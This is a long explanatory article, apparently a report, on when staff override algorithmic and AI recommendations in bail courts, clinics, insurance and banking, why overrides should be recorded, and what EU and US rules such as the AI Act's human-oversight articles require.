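This result is a poor guide to what would happen in a clinic, where a doctor can move the scope for a better view, ask about pain or hearing loss, and see the patient again the next week. Clinicians in the study had only the still image that the AI had. They could read it more skilfully than the AI, but they had no extra information about the patient. Extra information was the main advantage of the car-parts buyers and the Colorado social workers.

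The images were also unusual. The researchers left out completely normal ears and used only images on which two experts had independently agreed. This probably removed some of the most confusing cases. If the AI makes more mistakes on such cases, a larger share of rejections would be justified in a real clinic than in the study.

Some changes of mind also had little to do with the AI. In 33 assessments, the clinician's first diagnosis was correct and matched the AI's, but three months later the clinician gave a wrong answer with the AI's correct answer on the screen. Yi and colleagues attribute this to ordinary inconsistency over time. The median assessment took three seconds, so some of the 104 rejections may also have been slips rather than considered disagreements. On the other hand, all the clinicians did the unaided round first, so some may have done better in the second round because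 they had learned something or remembered an image.

### What separates good overrides from bad ones

Good overrides usually depend on information that the system lacks, but having that information is not enough. All the bail judges received reports containing facts that the algorithm ignored. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to predict each judge's decisions using only the facts that the original algorithm used. The better judges made better decisions than the second algorithm predicted, which suggests that the extra facts helped them. The worse judges made worse decisions than predicted, because the extra facts mostly added noise.

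NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that in a survey, the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors, including race, while the better ones gave more importance to drug or alcohol problems and to whether a defendant could afford bail. The worse judges also released fewer defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. At its lowest, their release rate was about 12 percentage points below its earlier level, and misconduct did not detectably change.

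Hearing about that defendant was some feedback, but one memorable failure is very little help in judging the next person. To learn when to override, staff would need to see the results of many decisions, including some where they followed the recommendation, and most never do. A buyer can see how a part sells if she keeps it on the shelf, but if she removes it, she can't see how it would have sold. The car-parts chain found out where its buyers went wrong by ignoring some of their decisions at random, but a court can't jail people at random to find out whether its judges are too lenient.

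People can also learn the wrong lesson from prompt feedback. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri analysed an online game in which players managed a virtual kitchen after its fastest cook had left. An algorithm recommended giving two of the four cooking jobs to the server, who cooked slowly. This seemed wrong, but it freed the other worker and let players achieve the best possible result, 34 time steps. Players followed this tip 24% to 48% of the time, whereas 83% to 88% followed a more intuitive but worse tip from previous players.

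One player tried the algorithm's tip immediately, needed 41 steps because the rest of his plan didn't suit it, and stopped using it. He then finished every remaining round in 38 steps. Another player ignored the tip for two rounds, taking 38 steps each time, then tried it and needed 36 and finally 34. The first player's conclusion was reasonable given the accurate feedback he had, but he based it on a single attempt. These were paid online participants playing a game, so the percentages are weak evidence about professional staff.

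Experience seems to help, though years in the job are a poor guide to who overrides correctly. Junior residents in the ear study were right much less often than their seniors when they rejected the AI, but senior residents did about as well as the professors, and the numbers are small. Among the bail judges, the better and worse groups had similar years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. If judges seldom learn whether the people they detained were dangerous, 20 years on the bench may make them more confident but no more accurate.

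Employers might like to give the power to override only to people who use it well, but those people are hard to identify. Even with nearly 38,000 cases, Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm but could not reliably measure each judge's performance. A hospital department with ten doctors and a few hundred overrides a year would have much less data. It may be easier to identify the kinds of case in which overrides help, as the car-parts trial did with new products.

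### What the override rate leaves out

The better and worse bail judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court manager could not have told from override rates alone which judges were better.

A change in the override rate can also be misleading. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual habits afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so overriding less often did little to improve accuracy. The judges may have wanted to avoid releasing someone against official advice while voters were paying attention.

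A recommendation can increase agreement by shielding people from blame if the decision turns out badly. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the person making it. The pressure to agree lowers the override rate whether the advice is good or bad.

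High override rates are no easier to interpret than low ones. The car-parts buyers rejected more than half of the software's recommendations and lost money overall. Screeners in Allegheny County declined about a third of the cases the tool marked as mandatory to investigate, and some of those decisions corrected for a fault the county had not yet found.

The right override rate also depends on how often the system is wrong, which can change suddenly. If a database fault raises a tool's error rate from 2% to 10%, good staff should override it more often, even though their skill and attitude haven't changed. A manager in Allegheny County who rewarded screeners for keeping overrides low would have favoured the people who trusted the faulty scores.

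## What goes wrong when overrides are not recorded?

Researchers could study how Allegheny County's screeners dealt with faulty scores because the county kept both the score each screener saw and the decision that followed. But in People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, Kaan Esendemir, who designs AI-assisted workflows for large companies, writes that organisations usually record the final outcome but don't always track disagreement with the model.

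An organisation that stores every recommendation and final decision can find many overrides by comparing the two, but it won't learn the reasons for them. The comparison also misses workarounds. When the claims handler re-enters a burst pipe as "storm", the model recommends payment and she pays, so the recommendation and the decision match.

### A thousand recommendations

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Staff notice and correct 60 of these without recording that they did so, and the other 40 lead to bad outcomes. The organisation therefore records a 4% rate of bad outcomes and no disagreements. Management credits the system alone, decides that human review is a waste of money and removes it. All 100 wrong recommendations now take effect, and the rate of bad outcomes rises to 10% even though the system is no worse than before.

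Suppose staff also mistakenly overrode 30 correct recommendations. While review was in place, there were 70 bad outcomes, 40 from wrong recommendations that staff followed and 30 from mistaken overrides. Review still helped overall, but without a log nobody can tell the 60 good overrides from the 30 bad ones.

If each recommendation has only one alternative, the number of bad outcomes is

*B* = *W* − *G* + *H*

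where *W* is the number of wrong recommendations, *G* the number of good overrides and *H* the number of harmful ones. The organisation sees only *B*, and very different situations can produce the same figure.

| Wrong recommendations (*W*) | Good overrides (*G*) | Harmful overrides (*H*) | Bad outcomes on record (*B*) | Bad outcomes if nobody could override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
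| 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 40 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 40 |

Removing human review would do harm in the first row, change nothing in the second and help in the third. A log with 90 entries would rule out the second row. But the first and third rows both have 90 overrides, so telling them apart would also require checking how those cases turned out.

With that check, the organisation could allow overrides only where they help, as the car-parts chain could for new products. Suppose burst pipes accounted for 50 of an insurer's 60 good overrides but only 5 of its 30 harmful ones. If the insurer allowed overrides only for burst pipes, it would have 100 − 50 + 5 = 55 bad outcomes, compared with 70 if it allowed all overrides and 100 if it allowed none.

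People Managing People suggests that managers count the documented overrides in three workflows over six months. If there are none, it argues, either the system has been so good that nobody found reason to disagree or staff have authority only on paper. A count of zero could also mean that overrides went unrecorded, as in the example, where staff overrode the system 90 times and documented none.

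Michigan's unemployment agency shows how badly a system can perform without human review, though its staff were not making unrecorded corrections. For almost two years, until August 2015, the agency let a computer system decide some cases of suspected benefit fraud by itself. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that 93% of the findings the state reviewed were wrong. According to the Associated Press (2017), the state had reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases.

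The agency also reviewed fraud cases that the computer had identified but in which staff had some involvement. It overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5% (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment insurance agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). This rate may be lower because staff caught some of the computer's errors or because they handled different kinds of cases.

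### When good alerts look bad

Staff can also make a system look less accurate than it is by acting on its correct warnings. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) examines this problem in hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and a doctor's treatment prevents it, the hospital's data will show the prediction as a false alarm.

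Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors respond and prevent 30 of the 50 from deteriorating. Only 20 of the 100 patients then deteriorate, so the alerts seem to be right 20% of the time when the true figure is 50%. In one research team's simulations, the share of alerts that seemed right was about 65% below the true share once the treatment rate had risen by 16 percentage points. The team warns that a hospital could needlessly update a good model, or abandon it.

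They propose correcting the figure with

true share = observed share − *C* / *A*

where *A* is the share of all patients who trigger an alert and *C* is the change in the overall rate of deterioration that the model has caused. In the example, *A* is 0.10 and *C* is −0.03, because 30 fewer patients in 1,000 deteriorate. The true share is therefore 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50.

To estimate *C*, the hospital needs to know how many patients received the treatment before and after it introduced the model, and how well the treatment works. The correction performed well in simulations, but it assumes that the hospital accounted for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients, which nobody can verify. The hospital therefore needs records of what staff did both when they followed alerts and when they overrode them.

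### How a fault spreads

Developers often train the next version of a model on data collected while staff used the last one. If staff have hidden their corrections, those data can make the next version worse. Suppose an insurer receives 100 burst-pipe claims, 10 of them fraudulent, and its handlers re-enter 50 of the honest ones as storm damage. Only 50 burst-pipe claims remain on record, 10 of them fraudulent, so the apparent fraud rate doubles from 10% to 20%. A new model trained on these records may be harsher on burst-pipe claims, which gives handlers more reason to re-enter them.

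Paying from a goodwill budget causes a different error. The customer gets her money, but the claim stays on file as rejected. If developers treat past rejections as correct, they will train the next model to reject more claims like hers.

An unrecorded override also fixes a problem for one person but leaves it in place for everyone else. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that was meant to make staff check a newly admitted patient's home medicines, but also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. That clinician can close the alert in a second, but others will keep having to close it until somebody tells the people who maintain it.

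Other hospitals may have the same fault. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) found similar patterns of malfunction across organisations and record systems. Common causes included changes to medical codes, software upgrades and moving alerts from one computing environment to another. If an upgrade has broken an alert at one hospital, others about to install it would benefit from knowing, but they can't learn this from clinicians who clicked past the alert and said nothing.

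Recorded overrides can expose such faults if someone reads them. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* reports that a student researcher at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, noticed some odd comments while reviewing overrides. Those comments led to the discovery of five malfunctions. The comments were already in the log, but the hospital group found the faults by chance.

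In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) then searched for malfunctions deliberately, classifying every alert rule that had at least ten override comments. The comments revealed malfunctions in at least 26% of all active rules in the system, according to the abstract. The alerts were rule-based, so the percentage may not apply to machine-learning models. The researchers suggest that even an organisation with little money could search for irritable words in its comments and read those comments first.

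### Two customers with the same burst pipe

Informal overrides also lead to unequal treatment that managers can't see. Suppose two customers have the same damage and the model recommends rejecting both claims. One handler follows the recommendation, while another pays from the goodwill budget. An auditor who checks the model will find that it made the same recommendation for both customers. The auditor would have to compare the claims with payments from the goodwill budget to discover that only one customer was paid.

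The second handler may have had a good reason, such as a call to the plumber. Or she may have liked one customer more, or given in to the one who complained most. If handlers help some groups of customers more than others, the insurer can't detect the pattern, because its claims records show no exceptions. A ban on overrides may make this worse if staff adjust the inputs instead, as Australia's aged care assessors could.

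Suppose the insurer later discovers that the plumber lied. The file contains a model score, the word "storm" and a payment. A manager can't tell from it whether the model missed the fraud or the handler changed the facts to get round a correct score. The handler may remember a persuasive phone call but has no note of it, and her false entry looks like dishonesty. A written override would have shown what she knew at the time and that she made the decision openly.

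An override log won't help an insurance employee who followed a recommendation despite her doubts. If the customer wins an appeal, the employee can show that she had doubts only if the insurer gave her somewhere to record them.

### What 742 recorded overrides show

A trial of an alert for doctors shows that requiring staff to record overrides solves only part of this. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed how primary care doctors responded to an alert about patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The trial ran at 15 clinics in the Boston area from February 2021 to February 2022. The alert followed fixed rules based on laboratory results and blood pressure readings. It recommended a blood test and either starting a blood pressure drug or changing the dose, and it offered an electronic consultation with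 a kidney specialist.

The alert appeared when a doctor opened the patient's chart, and it blocked further work until the doctor responded. Doctors could accept it, override it with a reason, or choose "remind me next visit". They overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%) and postponed another 182 (14.6%). The table shows the reasons they selected for overriding.

| Reason | Overrides | Share of the 742 |
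|---|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 38.1% |
| Will review chart | 188 | 25.3% |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 | 24.1% |
| Other | 81 | 10.9% |
| Will order different dose | 11 | 1.5% |

The three most common reasons, which account for 650 of the overrides, describe what the doctor plans to do next, not whether the doctor thinks the recommendation is wrong. An alert counts as overridden both when a doctor distrusts the reading and when a doctor agrees with the drug but wants to ask the patient first. A doctor who thought the alert was wrong could only choose "other" from the menu.

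Doctors also typed 98 comments, and some were much more informative. "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease) suggests the rule was applied to the wrong patient. "White coat syndrome" means the patient's blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it. "Angioedema to ACE!" refers to dangerous swelling caused by a class of drug that the alert could recommend. The alert was designed to suggest an alternative for patients with a recorded allergy to that class, so this patient's reaction may not have been entered in the right place.

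Other comments had little or nothing to do with the quality of the advice. One doctor wrote "Not PCP", meaning somebody else was the patient's main doctor. Another wrote "Never met him yet". A third asked in capitals for the removal of an alert that "STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT", and one typed only "x". Comments such as "Done" and "already discussed" suggest that some doctors overrode advice they had already followed.

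The log therefore exaggerates how often doctors rejected the advice. During the trial, 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alert received care in line with its recommendations, compared with 34.6% of patients whose doctors didn't see it. Blood pressure also fell more in the alert group. Samal and colleagues infer that some doctors closed the alert and then ordered the recommended care in their usual way.

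Doctors could postpone the alert without giving a reason, and they postponed some alerts at visit after visit. The researchers think these doctors may have been busy but found the information useful, or may have been avoiding the required explanation. If they were avoiding it, the log lacks reasons from the doctors most reluctant to give them.

### What doctors wrote and what they did

Many override reasons are promises, and Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) checked whether doctors kept them. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined alerts about harmful drug combinations at 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The alerts came from a database of about 5,000 rules. The researchers randomly chose eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, 496 in total.

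A physician and a pharmacist judged 158 of these overrides (about 32%) inappropriate because the two drugs together put the patient at risk of harm, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The researchers then checked the patients' charts for the other 338. In 121 cases, the prescriber had selected "will monitor as recommended", but the researchers found the relevant test within a set period (three weeks for a blood-clotting test, for example) in only 43 (35.5%). Prescribers promised to adjust a dose in 35 cases, and 21 of these (60%) led to an adjustment or suitable monitoring.

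These were the heaviest overriders, so prescribers in general may do better, and the data are from 2009 to 2011. But the finding matters because prescribers often give "will monitor" as their reason. It accounted for 43.9% of the overrides in this sample and 33.0% at the hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. A colleague who reads this reason in a log may assume that someone is watching the patient, which could be more dangerous than seeing no reason.

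A prescriber may have had a reason for an override even if the log doesn't show it. In 80 of the 496 overrides, the prescriber selected "other" and left the explanation blank. Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of them, often that the patient had taken both drugs before. Those prescribers may have thought it pointless to write the same thing twice.

Reasons can also fail to reach the person who needs them. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that some of the reasons users could select deferred to another party, although other users often can't see these reasons. If a doctor selects a reason that leaves the monitoring to a pharmacist, and the pharmacist never sees it, each may think the other is responsible.

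### What recording costs

Explaining an override takes time, and staff who have to do it frequently will look for the quickest way to finish. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3%, they selected "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why the physician approved it. They typed an explanation in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

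Even a short form can take up a lot of a clinician's time. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, estimate that a clinician who manages 200 patients with long-term conditions might respond to 400 to 600 AI recommendations a week. At ten seconds each, responding would take 67 to 100 minutes a week. They consider ten seconds intolerable and recommend one or two clicks, but a clinician can't explain with a click that a patient once had a dangerous reaction to a drug.

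A recording rule that makes staff explain overrides but not agreement also makes agreeing easier, so a worker must be surer that the advice is wrong before overriding it. Some good overrides will disappear along with the bad ones, and staff will replace others with workarounds. Forcing a response can also cause new mistakes. In the blood pressure trial, four patients apparently received drug orders that their doctors hadn't meant to sign. One patient found an unfamiliar drug on their medication list, and the doctor replied that there may have been a misunderstanding.

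Staff may accept the extra work if their employer treats it as part of the job. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *Gradual Voluntary Participation*, interviewed ten people at a European newsroom about taking part in decisions on AI. They were more willing to take part if the newsroom recognised this as legitimate work instead of adding it to their existing work. The study is small and concerns participation in general, but a hospital that asks for thoughtful override reasons without allowing time to write them is likely to get more entries like "x".

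Employees also have to consider who will read the log. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the support they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy caseloads and little guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because these attracted attention from their superiors, according to People Managing People's summary of an account by the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy regulator.

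An adviser at one of these offices could avoid trouble by accepting a category she thought wrong. The unemployed person then received the wrong support, and the algorithm appeared in the log to have been right. A promise not to punish honest overrides is hard to believe if the log also appears in performance reviews.

### Overrides as training data

Singh and colleagues want developers to use overrides to improve clinical AI. Developers already train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. An override provides a similar comparison, because the clinician has chosen one action over the one the system recommended. It may be more valuable than a chatbot user's preference, since the clinician is an expert and the patient's later health gives some evidence of whether the choice was good.

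Singh and colleagues' central example is a drug for heart failure. If 35 of 50 doctors override a recommendation to prescribe it because they lack experience with it, a system that treats every override as a correction will stop recommending the drug, even though it would help patients. They call this "suppression bias". To avoid it, they divide overrides into five types, each calling for a different response.

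| Type | Example | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has said she isn't taking her tablets, but her chart doesn't show it | Give the system the missing information |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is high | Change the system's view of which action is better |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but has no time to discuss the drug at this visit | Leave the case out of the training data |
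| Protocol | The clinic requires a heart specialist's approval first | Add the clinic's rule to the system |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never prescribed the drug and refers the patient to a specialist | Offer the nurse practitioner support |

Clinicians don't label their overrides by type, so another model has to infer the type from their past behaviour, their colleagues' choices and any reasons they gave. This could be difficult. In the blood pressure study, for example, "will discuss with patient" could fit at least four of the five types.

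The system also gives more weight to skilled clinicians. In simplified form, it assumes that the probability of a clinician preferring her own action *a* to the recommendation *r* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*β*(*V*<sub>*a*</sub> − *V*<sub>*r*</sub>)</sup>)

where *V* is the value of each action and *β* is higher for more skilled clinicians. If her action is better by 1 unit, she will prefer it 62% of the time when *β* is 0.5 and 95% of the time when *β* is 3. The system works backwards from this. It treats an override by a skilled clinician as strong evidence that her action was better, and one by an unskilled clinician as weak evidence.

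This weighting matters because many overrides are mistaken. If developers treated all 90 overrides in the example of 1,000 recommendations as corrections, a third of those corrections would be wrong. The share would be higher for the clinicians who diagnosed ear disease, since most of their rejections of the AI's answer ended in a wrong diagnosis.

But the weighting works only if the system can identify skilled clinicians. At first, it would rely on qualifications, specialty and years of experience, though experience did not distinguish the better bail judges from the worse ones. Later, it would estimate a clinician's skill from how closely her choices match those it predicts for someone who knows the right action. The system may therefore rate a doctor as unskilled when she notices a fault that her colleagues miss, and give her overrides less weight.

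Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity. They propose testing the trained system against patients' outcomes and rejecting it if the actions it prefers are associated with worse health. The results need careful interpretation, because a patient admitted to hospital after an override might have been admitted anyway. They also warn that if the system wrongly stops recommending a treatment, clinicians can no longer accept or override that recommendation, so the system stops receiving the data that could correct the mistake. The override rate may then be low even though the system is wrong.

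The proposal could also discourage the honesty it depends on. It includes a dashboard showing supervisors which clinicians have skill gaps, based partly on their overrides. A clinician who knows this has a reason to accept advice she doubts or to work around it. The researchers work for a company called Altitude and developed the framework from a single deployment. They have not yet reported tests of its predictions.

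### Changing the words or changing the decision

A person can edit an AI's draft letter or report without disagreeing with its substance. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a way to record whether an edit reflects disagreement in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft technical standard from the company Brightbeam AI for work that people share with AI agents. When a reviewer edits an agent's draft, the software stores the original, the changes and the reviewer's reason. The reviewer can also mark whether the edit preserves the original decision or replaces it.

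If reviewers often edit an agent's output but keep its decision, this suggests that the agent decides well but writes poorly. Frequent replacements suggest that either the agent or the reviewers may be making poor decisions. An organisation that counts both edits and replacements as errors could waste months improving the agent's decisions when its letters only need a friendlier tone.

It isn't always clear whether an edit preserves an agent's decision or changes it. In an example from Shahid and colleagues, a reviewer softens an agent's reply to a customer whose order arrived damaged, and adds that they have requested a goodwill credit. The record marks the decision as preserved, but another reviewer might reasonably call the offer of money a new decision. Under the standard, each organisation decides what "preserved" means, so two teams' figures may not be comparable.

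The mark also can't show whether a replacement was right. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, if all 90 overrides replaced the system's decision, the 60 good ones and the 30 bad ones would carry the same mark. Shahid and colleagues caution against automatically treating override records as true, because reviewers can be rushed, biased or inconsistent. They also acknowledge that the standard can't detect when a person approves a draft without reading it. To separate the good overrides from the bad, the organisation would have to investigate the cases afterwards, including some in which staff agreed with the system.

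## What does the law require?

The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013 already requires some banks to investigate their staff's overrides afterwards. These banks have permission to use their own models to grade borrowers by how likely they are to default. The worse the grade, the more capital the bank generally has to hold against losses, so an employee who moves a borrower into a better grade may be correcting the model or just saving the bank money.

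Article 172(3) of the regulation addresses this risk by requiring banks to document when human judgement may override the inputs or outputs of the rating process, and which staff approve overrides. Banks must also record each override and who was responsible, then analyse how the overridden cases perform, both overall and by the individual responsible.

Suppose staff move 400 borrowers from a grade in which 2% default to one in which 1% default. About four defaults would suggest that the staff's grade was right, and about eight would suggest that the model's was. One employee's results are harder to interpret. If she made 40 of these overrides and saw no defaults, that would be weak evidence that she was right. Assuming defaults are independent, the chance of seeing none is 67% if her grade is right and 45% if the model's is.

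The bank also sees these outcomes only when it lends, so it faces the same selective-labels problem as a bail court.

Guidelines reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) let banks override inputs as well as outputs. A bank employee who replaces an outdated income figure and records the change is using a power the bank has given her. The claims handler who typed "storm" also changed an input, but her entry was false and she hid her reason.

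Regulators elsewhere have similar rules. The Central Bank of Bahrain (2008) requires banks to name the staff who approve overrides of model-based ratings and to track how those overrides perform. CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, also requires a bank's risk managers to review overrides by business staff before they take effect. Staff must not ignore an approved model's output because it is bad for business. A day's delay for review is probably acceptable for a company's credit rating, but it isn't for a patient with a sepsis alert.

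### American guidance drops the subject

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on models. They advised banks to document overrides, examine the reasons for them and track how they performed (OCC, 2011). According to the guidance, a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve results, is often a sign that the model needs revision. Consistent improvement is better evidence of a fault in the model, because a high rate may only mean that staff are making mistakes, as the car-parts buyers did.

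On 17 April 2026, the regulators replaced this guidance with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which doesn't mention overrides. It still encourages banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and to use feedback from staff. A bank may well log overrides for those purposes, but the guidance no longer includes an instruction to do so.

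The new guidance is also explicitly unenforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from managing models badly. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI, agents and purely rule-based software, and leaves banks to decide what controls those need.

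The regulators argue that a practice that suits one bank may not suit another, and a small bank with two simple models may gain little from a formal override log. A large lender whose staff change hundreds of credit decisions a month has more reason to keep one, but the guidance no longer gives examiners a specific passage to cite if the lender keeps no record of those changes. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, so more guidance may follow.

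### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act applies to many more employers. Its rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" AI systems, which fall into two main groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit assessment. AI in medical devices and other products regulated by the safety laws listed in Annex I can also be high-risk.

Many of the tools that staff override are in neither group. Annex III covers the pricing of life and health insurance but doesn't mention household claims, so the model that flagged the burst pipe would probably not be high-risk. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover the kidney disease alert in the Boston trial, which followed fixed rules.

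The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text on human oversight. The provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
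- intervene in the system's operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

The fourth item covers several ways staff already respond to advice they distrust. A recruiter who receives an AI ranking of job applicants might disregard it and read every application herself. She might override it by interviewing someone the system ranked last. If the system has already sent that person a rejection, she would need a way to reverse it.

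The stop button stops the whole system, or at least the part that is running. Article 14 requires the system to have one but doesn't specify which employee may use it when stopping the system would disrupt everyone else's work.

A provider must help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. The provider doesn't have to show that overseers resist this tendency, and a warning on the screen might be enough to make them aware of it without changing what they do.

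If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work. For the other systems it covers, Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to intervene, but doesn't require them to check every output.

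A deployer still has these duties when a person makes the final decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, which say that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The article also notes that an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs can count as the provider, and would then have to build in the controls itself.

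### What the deployer must do

Article 14 makes an override technically possible, but an employee may still lack permission to use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. A hospital that buys software with an override button but bars all staff from using it would have trouble showing that its overseers had authority.

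The Act doesn't give that authority to every employee who sees a recommendation. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff, so a lender could let a small central team reverse credit decisions and give branch staff no such power. At the German bank, loan officers could neither override the system nor understand the reasons for its decisions. Under the new rules, someone would need authority over the system, but it might not be the officer who deals with the customer. The loan officers might be no better off unless they could refer cases to the central team.

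The bank's officers would also have to stop hiding their use of the AI. Deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or help make them, must tell those people that the system is being used in their case. An officer could no longer present a rejection as an ordinary human decision, though she might still give the wrong reason for it.

Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is acceptable. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the relevant authority without undue delay. If they identify a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

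A hospital would not usually have to suspend the tool because a nurse overrode one mistaken output. It might have to after fifty overrides for the same fault, because it would then have reason to think the tool was putting patients at risk. If nurses worked around the fault without recording it, the people responsible for suspending the tool might not know about the risk. Article 26 places the duty to suspend on the hospital, so a nurse who discovers the danger can't use it as authority to switch the tool off for everyone.

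Deployers must keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, if they control them, for at least six months. Financial institutions must instead follow the record-keeping rules in EU financial law. A log may show that someone changed a result, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires that person to write down why, or the deployer to find out whether the change was right. If a customer disputes a decision a year later, a deployer that kept its logs for only six months may have nothing left to examine.

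### When the duties begin

The EU has postponed these rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in products covered by Annex I. According to the National Law Review, the earlier date applies to AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, which the rules would otherwise have covered from August 2026. The later date applies to AI in products such as medical devices and machinery.

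According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include both articles on oversight. A recruiter in the EU could therefore benefit from those articles eight months before a nurse who uses AI in a medical device.

Under the transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies to many high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems meant for public authorities have their own deadline. A private clinic that keeps an old diagnostic tool unchanged might never have to give its staff the powers in Article 14.

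### Protection for people who object

An employee can have full authority to override a system and still expect trouble for using that authority. The AI Act requires deployers to support the people who oversee the system, but its articles on oversight do not expressly forbid deployers from punishing those people for overriding too often. Former NaviHealth case managers complained of that kind of pressure.

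The EU's Platform Work Directive does protect one group of overseers, the staff who oversee automated decisions at digital labour platforms, such as companies that assign deliveries or taxi rides through an app. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing this job. For example, if software cuts a courier's bonus because he was late, and an overseer restores it because a road was closed, the platform may not penalise the overseer.

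The directive separately requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, an overseer there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

Even with this protection, an overseer might struggle to prove why her employer punished her. A platform that gave several reasons for dismissing her, as NaviHealth did with Amber Lynch, could deny that her overrides were among them.

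The AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblowing Directive to people who report infringements of the Act, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*. The directive protects them against retaliation, but eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that this protection did not apply automatically before 2 August 2026. The directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, which warns that some countries may apply it to AI late.

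This protection covers reports of breaches of the law, and a bad recommendation isn't necessarily a breach. A nurse who reports that half her alerts are false may only be describing a poor product. If she reports that the hospital hasn't trained its overseers, she may be describing a breach of Article 26, but only once that article applies to the hospital's system. Whistleblowers gained protection well before many of the duties they might report on came into effect. Until those duties apply, other laws on product safety or public health may protect her.

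Where the nurse reports also matters. The Commission's AI Office runs an online tool for whistleblowers. The Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days, and says within 14 whether it has the authority to handle the case. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the tool covers providers of general-purpose AI models, and providers or deployers of systems that the AI Office supervises directly. A hospital that uses a diagnostic AI system may not be covered, in which case she would need to report to a national authority.

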